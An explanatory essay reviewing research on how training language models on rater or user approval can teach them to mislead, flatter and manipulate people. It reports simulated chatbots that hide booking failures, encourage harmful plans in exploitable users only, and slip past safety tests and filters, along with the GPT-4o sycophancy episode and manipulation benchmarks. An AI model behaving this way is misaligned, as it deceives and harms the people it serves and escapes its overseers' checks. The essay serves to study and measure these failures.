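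The original result is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Wen and colleagues told their critics that limited information was part of the design, but hadn't said so in the paper. Still, the two results together fit the incentive to hide failures. Training improved accuracy when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, but improved the presentation instead when neither was possible. The second situation may become more common as developers assign tasks that are too hard for models to do and too long for raters to check.

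Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three set-ups. They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the 28% of answers that remained wrong had become more convincing to people. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on feedback from end users has already had this effect in deployed products.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also became more likely to use empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

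### A habit or a plan?

A system can learn to mislead people without planning to. The robot in OpenAI's account began by moving at random. Some of its movements presumably put the hand in front of the object by accident, evaluators preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common. The robot needed no information about the evaluators. Wen and colleagues' programming model is similar. A reward for passing two simple tests favours code that works on simple inputs. People checking code in a hurry also write simple tests, so the model could pass those tests without predicting anything about the person.

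Planning to deceive requires more. A planner would have to foresee the rater's false belief and choose the action because of it.

One way to judge whether a system is misleading people deliberately is to check whether it had access to the truth. In most of Wen and colleagues' reading questions, the model hadn't seen the relevant part of the passage, so its confident arguments were closer to bluffing than to lying. Researchers can also look inside a model. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had been almost perfect (99.3%) at detecting when a model built to sabotage code was doing so. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal representation of misleading anyone, or the method may only recognise the deliberate kind of sabotage on which other researchers had tested it.

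A researcher could test whether the booking assistant suppresses error messages out of habit or through planning by telling the trained model, for the first time and without further training, that the user has the full log. If it acts out of habit, it should keep suppressing them, but if it plans, it should stop. Retraining the assistant with some users able to see its error messages would be a weaker test, because selection alone could teach it to be honest with those users.

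The way a misleading tactic first appears can also help show whether selection or planning produced it. Selection can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, so it would be hard for selection to explain a tactic that suits an unfamiliar situation on the first attempt when training had rewarded nothing similar. Such a tactic would not prove planning either, because language models are trained on many accounts of people deceiving each other and the model might be copying one.

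Lang and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its o1 model sometimes gave information it knew to be incorrect, or left out something important. Selection can produce misleading answers even when a model doesn't know they are wrong, so knowledge of the error makes planning more plausible. But a model can also learn to state a known falsehood because such statements earned approval, without working out what the rater will believe. Selection alone can explain the robot hand and Wen and colleagues' results.

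## What happens when a model is trained on the approval of its own users?

RLHF can teach a model to mislead paid raters, but the model usually has no information about the person who will judge a particular answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. By contrast, chatbot users' messages often show what they want to hear, how much they know and how upset they are, and some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. Training on these users' own ratings can favour a different approach for each kind of person.

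Companies have good reasons to train on these ratings anyway. Users provide them for free, unlike paid raters. Satisfied users also tend to come back, and ratings could help a chatbot suit its answers to different people. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues list these reasons in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the source of the booking assistant that hides its errors. They then test what such training can do to a model.

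Some paid raters, including those who produced the HH-RLHF dataset, chat with the model before judging it and so reveal something about themselves, as users do. But a rater playing the part of a user has much less at stake than a user deciding whether to leave her husband.

### When two users in a hundred are exploitable

Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's users rate honest answers 0.8 on average and flattery 0.2. The other 2% want reassurance so badly that they rate honest answers 0.2 and flattery 0.9.

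| Policy | Score from ordinary users | Score from exploitable users | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty to everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Flattery to everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Flattery only to exploitable users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering only the exploitable users earns the highest average, 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802. Those users get the worst possible treatment, since they never hear an honest answer. The average is only 0.014 higher than with honesty to everyone. Most users would notice no change, and a company that tracked the average would think the chatbot had improved slightly.

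This works only because the model can tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone alike and a share f of users were exploitable, flattery would gain 0.7f and lose 0.6 × (1 − f), so it would produce a net gain only if f were above about 46%. A model that could identify exploitable users perfectly would gain 0.7f by flattering only them, however few there were.

Real clues are less reliable. Flattering a user increases the model's expected reward when the chance that she is exploitable, judging by her messages, is above the same 46%. Because only 2% of users are exploitable, a clue would have to be about 42 times as common among exploitable users as among ordinary ones to reach that threshold. One needy message probably wouldn't be enough evidence, but months of remembered conversations might be.

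Training can still reinforce the policy even though the average barely changes. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using individual conversations, and in a conversation with an exploitable user, flattery gets 0.7 more reward than honesty. With fewer such users, the model has fewer of these conversations to learn from, but each one rewards flattery just as strongly.

### Four simulated services

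Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 conversation openings, and other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let the new version talk to the simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

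| Service | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Not hearing about an error | Claim success, question the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | The good experience they had if they went ahead | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
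| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The chatbot learned harmful tactics within a few rounds of training, and they became more extreme over time. The speed surprised the researchers, because training could only reinforce answers the chatbot produced, and at first very few of them were harmful. Similar training also made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

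The researchers acknowledge that the advice service is unrealistic, because its simulated users always enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can earn approval by changing what someone does, as well as by saying something pleasant.

Many people in therapy welcome a hard truth, so it is also implausible that all of them would reward encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran the therapy service again with two kinds of user. Exploitable users, whose descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others, whose descriptions implied they were independent, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one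 pair of almost identical prompts, changing the user's character traits changed the advice. The chatbot also targeted exploitable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but nobody planted this one, and its trigger was a type of person. The researchers add that users could create such behaviour through their ratings, deliberately or by accident, if a chatbot remembers who they are.

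### Harmful advice for the user's own good

The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning where users couldn't see it. They gave it pairs of users who were identical except for the traits that marked one as exploitable. With the exploitable user, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for that person, even when this required misreading what they had said. It often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit, but rarely an openly harmful motive.

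Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They did not use written reasoning during training, so the ratings could not have rewarded these excuses directly. Having the chatbot reason first almost never stopped the harmful advice. This weakens the hope that a model will catch its own mistakes if it thinks before answering.

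The written reasoning suggests that the chatbot was planning to manipulate people, but it doesn't prove this, because what a model writes before an answer doesn't always reflect how it arrives at the answer. A model that had simply learned to encourage people with certain traits could produce the same excuses afterwards. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

Publicly available safety tests missed most of the change. The researchers gave the trained models a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Even models trained only on exploitable users often scored about the same as before, and the therapy chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. This is to be expected when a model targets particular users, because few prompts in a general test resemble those users.

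### Why safety data and filtering only partly worked

One attempted remedy was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy service, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was fixed. The safety examples probably taught the chatbot how to answer other questions, while exploitable users kept rewarding harmful answers to their own questions, and the chatbot could learn both behaviours because they applied in different situations.

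The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction and a written set of principles. They also tried having it score harm from 1 to 5 and remove anything above 2, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits did not always add up when the researchers combined them.

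Filtering failed for different reasons in different services. For therapy and political questions, GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training only on borderline conversations that had passed the filter. Getting a thumbs-up for mild encouragement apparently taught it to encourage people more strongly. For bookings and first-time advice, the harmful conversations were subtler and GPT-4o-mini missed many of them. With filtering, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to catch because users eventually discover that they have no ticket, but may never learn that the chatbot had a reason to discourage them from travelling.

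### How far can simulated users be trusted?

No real person took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such a chatbot and collecting people's ratings would have been very expensive and might have been unethical. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers in some situations.

That is a fair argument, but the chatbot must also be able to recognise this minority of users. The simulation made this easy because each conversation began with a description that showed which kind of user was talking. Real conversations don't begin with one, and it is unknown how often people's messages would give a clue as strong as the targeting example requires.

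In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) made the clues less obvious in two of the services. For first-time advice, exploitable users differed from others only in how much their messages seemed to seek approval. For political questions, they seemed more set in their views. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were exploitable, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would find such users if they were rare. After training, one of the models told an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin that she would be foolish not to try smoking. But it suggested healthy ways to relax to an anxious new parent.

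Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other users, and compared this gap with the model's size. Larger models tended to have a smaller gap in therapy (a correlation of −0.84), but a wider one in first-time advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, the researchers made the advice service more like the therapy service one step at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy only when the researchers also described users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed the difference in writing style. They conclude that larger models are better at responding to explicit warnings but also better at exploiting subtle hints. This is a concern for general-purpose chatbots, because people who want approval rarely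 describe themselves as vulnerable, and the chatbot usually has no instruction to act as a therapist.

The training method also matters. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the earlier experiments collected 160 conversations in each round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so even a very rare harmful reply could influence training if a user loved it. They instead used a method called GRPO to compare five answers to the same prompt, so a model that almost never gave harmful answers seldom had one to reinforce. Safety training provided some protection. Two models with about 7 billion parameters that were trained without it exploited users in therapy about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But this protection was hard to predict. Three models from the same family treated both groups of users alike at the start, yet one ended up exploiting people more than the smaller models in the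 family did. Most of the seven safety tests the researchers tried were also poor predictors, although a sycophancy test predicted the results for first-time advice well.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bad habits learned from biased users spread to other tasks. The researchers simulated therapy conversations with users who wanted sound advice and biased users who wanted support for something harmful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own conversations and then gave it a separate test of deception. With no biased users, the model was deceptive in 27.9% of cases. With 10% biased users, this rose to 30.5% when the model was trained to imitate its best-rated conversations and 31.1% when it was trained with KTO. With only biased users, the figures were 36.5% and 32.2%.

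The effect of a small biased minority is modest and may partly be noise. With imitation, the model was less deceptive when 20% of users were biased (28.8%) than when 10% were. The paper also gives identical figures for both training methods with no biased users, so the KTO results may lack a separate control. The larger increase with imitation at higher shares of biased users is better evidence that dishonesty can spread beyond the conversations that rewarded it.

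### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A few months after the first of these experiments, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on ratings from real users. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

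OpenAI initially said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a more detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

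Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company decided to release the model based on the favourable test and trial results, despite the expert testers' concerns.

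The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people, a trial that counts thumbs-up will make the flattery look like an improvement. The testers weren't asking for personal advice and had no reason to enjoy flattery, which may be why they noticed something the ratings didn't show.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. In its first account, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could penalise flattery that people later regret, but it can also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it. Ryan Lowe,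 a former OpenAI employee, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

This episode shows that a leading company used its users' approval as a reward and released a model that harmed, or at least risked harming, some of the people it pleased. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were to blame, because OpenAI changed several things at once, said only that the ratings had probably amplified the problem, and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

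The update also differed from the simulations in that it seems to have made the model flatter people in general, which is why the problem was obvious within days. If the model had flattered only 2% of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, it would still have affected 10 million people, but the other 98% would have had nothing to complain about.

### Do people reward advice that harms them?

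Simulated users rewarded bad advice because researchers told them to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people also reward bad advice when they ask about a quarrel.

Researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

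In three experiments with 2,405 American participants, some got a reply that approved of their behaviour and others got one that disapproved. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on a 7-point scale.

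| Outcome | Imagined conflict, with varied tone | Imagined conflict, with varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

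People preferred the adviser that made them less willing to repair a relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to their judgements either. Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, which suggests that many did not realise it was flattering them.

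Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply to compare with, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, not whether they later apologised. In the conversations about real conflicts, some participants may have been right, in which case approval did them no harm.

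Even so, the experiments suggest that the targeting example is too optimistic about ordinary users. In that example, 98% of people prefer honesty, but Cheng and colleagues' participants on average preferred to be told that they were right. If most users feel that way about their quarrels, a chatbot could raise its ratings by flattering everyone who asks about one, without singling out a vulnerable minority. The participants' preference was much weaker than the one in the example, at around half a point to a point on a 7-point scale, but a reward model can learn a small preference if enough people share it.

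### Thumbs-up in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person situationally disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a conversation what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model screened the conversations and a stronger one rated those that remained. In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

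Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

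When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with users and rarely by inventing claims. In some conversations, users said that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most of these users asked for confirmation and built on its replies, so their claims grew as the conversation went on. In other conversations, Claude declared someone's partner abusive or wrote messages that the user sent unchanged.

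Writing a message at someone's request isn't manipulation in itself, and many people are glad of the help. But some users came back to say they regretted it. One group of conversations contained phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that 0.018% of conversations had led users to act against their values and 0.048% had led them to adopt false beliefs. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not tell the chatbot.

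Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined a separate collection of conversations with user feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. In a set of artificial examples, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

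This is the closest evidence so far to what Williams and colleagues simulated, because real users gave the ratings and nobody told them what to prefer. A developer who rewarded thumbs-up would, on average, be rewarding the potential for harm. But the evidence doesn't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the harmful parts of a conversation, since people who leave feedback aren't typical and those who confide in a chatbot may rate it highly anyway. Users' beliefs also help to explain the ratings, because most people who had adopted a false belief went on believing it and so thought Claude had been right.

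Harmful conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the new models caused the increase. The people leaving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust chatbots more.

In the week of conversations from December, about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and the potential for harm rose steadily with vulnerability. This pattern would appear if the chatbot had learned to target and exploit vulnerable people, but also if it treated everyone alike, because people in a crisis are more likely to ask whether their fears are justified or what they should do. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving the same questions to versions of Claude trained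 with and without users' ratings, and varying only what each version is told about the person asking.

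## How can manipulation be measured?

Studies of manipulation measure four quantities that are easy to confuse. Capability is how much a system can change what people believe or do. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative means when nobody has told it to. Exposure is how many people encounter the behaviour and how often. Harm is how much worse off it leaves them.

A system can score high on one measure of manipulation and low on another. AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters when researchers told them to persuade, which is evidence of capability but not of propensity. Companion apps often plead with users who say goodbye, so their propensity is high, but when an app claimed to exist only for the user, people stayed just 26 seconds longer than they did after a neutral farewell. Conversations in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality are rare, but Claude has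 so many users that many people still have one.

A rough estimate of total harm multiplies the number of conversations, the share that contain a manipulative attempt, the chance that an attempt changes what the user does, and the loss when it does. Two invented products show why no single factor is enough:

| | Shopping assistant | Investment adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 10,000 |
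| Share with a manipulative attempt | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 20% |
| Loss when it succeeds | £5 | £5,000 |
| People who lose money | 20,000 | 20 |
| Total loss | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The shopping assistant would look ten times worse than the investment adviser on a test of propensity, and the adviser would look ten times worse on a test of capability. The total losses are equal, but most people would worry more about the twenty customers who each lost £5,000. The estimate also ignores failed attempts, which still wrong people if manipulation is wrong because of how it treats their reasoning.

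### Measuring tactics and effects separately

The largest study to measure both tactics and effects is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition, or how to split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. One version was also told to use manipulative tactics. The other was told only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

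The researchers measured whether people crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side they were being pushed towards. For people who began neutral or already on that side, they measured whether the person moved at least halfway to the end. They also gave people a chance to act, by signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and by giving up or staking part of a bonus. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers debriefed participants afterwards.

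To measure the process, a language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own perception.

The table shows how much the chatbot multiplied the odds of each outcome, compared with the cards. The first figure in each cell is for the version instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the version given only a goal. "n.s." means the figure is not significantly different from 1, which would mean no effect.

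| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 (n.s.) |
| Became much more convinced | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 (n.s.) / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 (n.s.) / 1.16 (n.s.) | 1.07 (n.s.) / 1.05 (n.s.) |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 (n.s.) / 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 (n.s.) / 1.02 (n.s.) |

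In the finance experiments, 62% of people who began on the other side switched after talking to the version with only a goal, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The results for health may be weak partly because the health cards were more persuasive. They looked like reviews from other users, and 46% of people switched after reading them.

In the policy experiments, the version instructed to manipulate used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but the two did not differ significantly on any outcome. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

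The outcome measures count everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured persuasive efficacy. One model used none of the eight tactics in 91% of its replies, so much of its effect probably came from ordinary persuasion.

Results from one country also did not carry over well to others. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more willing to act or spend money, although fewer became much more convinced. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats a shift in belief as a measurable early effect of manipulation. That makes sense for a short experiment, but the Indian results show that belief is an unreliable guide to behaviour.

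### Does one test predict another?

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether manipulativeness is a stable trait, which would let a developer measure it once and apply the result everywhere. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, a model acting as a seller answered a buyer's factual questions about a product that might be defective. In another, an assistant sorted a manager's email under hidden pressure to keep certain topics, such as billing complaints, away from her.

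The researchers varied the reward for success, how much manipulation would help, and the instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to permitting it. They then ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative as a seller. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

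The pressures that mattered also varied by setting. Sellers misled buyers mainly when the product was bad, and their instructions mattered less. In the email setting, instructions mattered most. Given permission, Llama 3.3 hid messages on the unwelcome topic 72 percentage points more often than other messages, while Claude hid almost none. Llama hid about a fifth of the messages on that topic even when its instructions forbade it. Zaman and colleagues suggest that difficulty matters most when a model can misstate facts, and that instructions and penalties matter most when it can manipulate through its actions or commitments. They predicted the email result, which supports the idea, but a statistical test that allowed for the small number of settings was inconclusive (p = 0.106).

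The near-zero average correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. With only six models, the correlation between two settings would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The settings also scored different things, which may explain some of the disagreement between them. The debate score measured how far jurors' beliefs moved, which is closer to capability than propensity. The score in a game about a shared fund measured how little a model contributed, which is closer to selfishness. Even so, a company that has tested its model only as a seller has no evidence about how the model would behave as a companion.

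General ability doesn't reliably predict manipulation either. *CogManip* (2026) scored 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios. Stronger models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that training can separate manipulation from general ability.

### The customer who says that money is tight

A system's average rate of manipulation can hide which people it manipulates. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, looked for this kind of targeting in customer service. In one example, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

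The researchers built 540 such decisions across 12 areas of life and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. They first recorded which option each model recommended by itself, then made the other option the company's goal. Each message from a vulnerable customer had a twin that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." If e is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a lever, the targeting effect is

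τ = (e_goal − e_no goal, vulnerable customers) − (e_goal − e_no goal, matched customers)

The first bracket measures how much the goal increases such replies to vulnerable customers. Subtracting the second removes any increase that other customers also experience.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do it. Among the nine open models, stating the goal openly raised the share of replies that pushed the worse option from 13.9% to 54.1%. The targeting effect was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were targeted slightly less than their twins, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

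Two of the three models that did not target these customers came from OpenAI. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3%, but it used financial strain to influence customers less often when they were short of money than when they weren't. A model can therefore be fairly prone to steering people without singling out those who are vulnerable.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider who saw only the conversation could tell an exploitative sales push from an ordinary one. Existing language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also had the customer's message.

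The detectors made more mistakes with vulnerable customers, for whom mistakes matter most. For the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% for the matched customers. A likely reason is that sympathetic and exploitative replies to someone in distress both mention the distress, so they share much of their vocabulary. Detection was also worse for kinds of vulnerability missing from the training data.

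Detecting whether a company had instructed its assistant to push users was harder still. Researchers often report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The AUROC was about 94% for openly stated goals. When the company told its assistant to hide the goal, the AUROC fell to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones. Adding hidden goals to the training data raised the AUROC for closed models to 84%, but a regulator may not know in advance how a company words its instructions.

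These were single replies to invented customers, so the study measured the propensity to manipulate under a company's orders, but not whether anyone would have taken the voucher.

### What a transcript can show

Scoring transcripts is cheap and puts nobody at risk. In an early example, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now superseded, with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour. The behaviours appeared in 48% of conversations on average. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase. Encouraging a false sense of friendship appeared in 77%, and sycophancy in 13%.

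These figures don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen to provoke it. The low figure for sycophancy also depends on the prompts, since models took the user's side about half the time on the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used. Kran and colleagues scored one reply per prompt, so they could not have found a tactic that develops over weeks. They also had no access to the private instructions in commercial products, which may add or remove manipulative behaviour.

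Three language models did the scoring, and one of them, Gemini, rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two did.

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, replaced the overall verdict with a check of individual facts. Their system splits the information that a model had into single facts and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3 for its importance. It then scores how far the reply omits the fact, distorts it, changes the subject or makes it vague. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and their average is m. The deception index is the weighted average

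M = Σ w m / Σ w

Suppose the booking assistant from earlier sections has information showing that the booking failed (weight 3) and that the hotel has a pool (weight 1). It tells the user that she is all set and will love the pool. The failure scores 1 for omission, 1 for distortion and 0 for the others, so m is 0.5. The pool scores 0. The index is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.375, and an auditor can see which fact produced it.

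On 600 single replies that people had labelled, this method reached an AUROC of 0.935, against 0.899 for simply asking a language model whether the reply was deceptive. On 47 longer dialogues, its AUROC was only 0.654. Two methods that judged each dialogue as a whole did worse than guessing, at 0.399 and 0.304, so they tended to rate the deceptive dialogues as more honest than the honest ones. The figures are uncertain with so few dialogues, but a judge that works on single replies can't be trusted to work on long conversations.

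The method also depends on having the facts. If the record of the booking conversation leaves out the tool's error message, the false confirmation looks accurate. Many manipulative replies don't distort any facts. A companion that says "You're leaving already?" would probably get a low score from Cai and colleagues' system, although Kran and colleagues' categories might catch it. Neither method records what happened to the user.

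Better judges would help, but people may not agree on what the judges should look for. The judge in DeepMind's study was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% on a set of mostly difficult ones. When experts reviewed some of the difficult replies, their agreement with the judge scored 0.15 and their agreement with ordinary raters scored −0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can't train a reliable detector for such cases without reliable human verdicts.

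### What would she have wanted otherwise?

A perfect transcript does not show what the user would have wanted without the system. Suppose a woman talks to a companion app for three hours a day and says she is happy with that. She would say the same whether she had found something she values or the app had changed her tastes, and nobody can observe how her year would have gone without it.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. If thousands of similar people are randomly given different versions of an app, the average difference between the groups shows what effect the versions had, though not which individuals they changed. Researchers can also ask new users what they want from the app and how long they hope to spend on it, before the app can influence them. A later departure from those answers is a reason to investigate, but not proof of manipulation, because people's wishes can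 change for good reasons.

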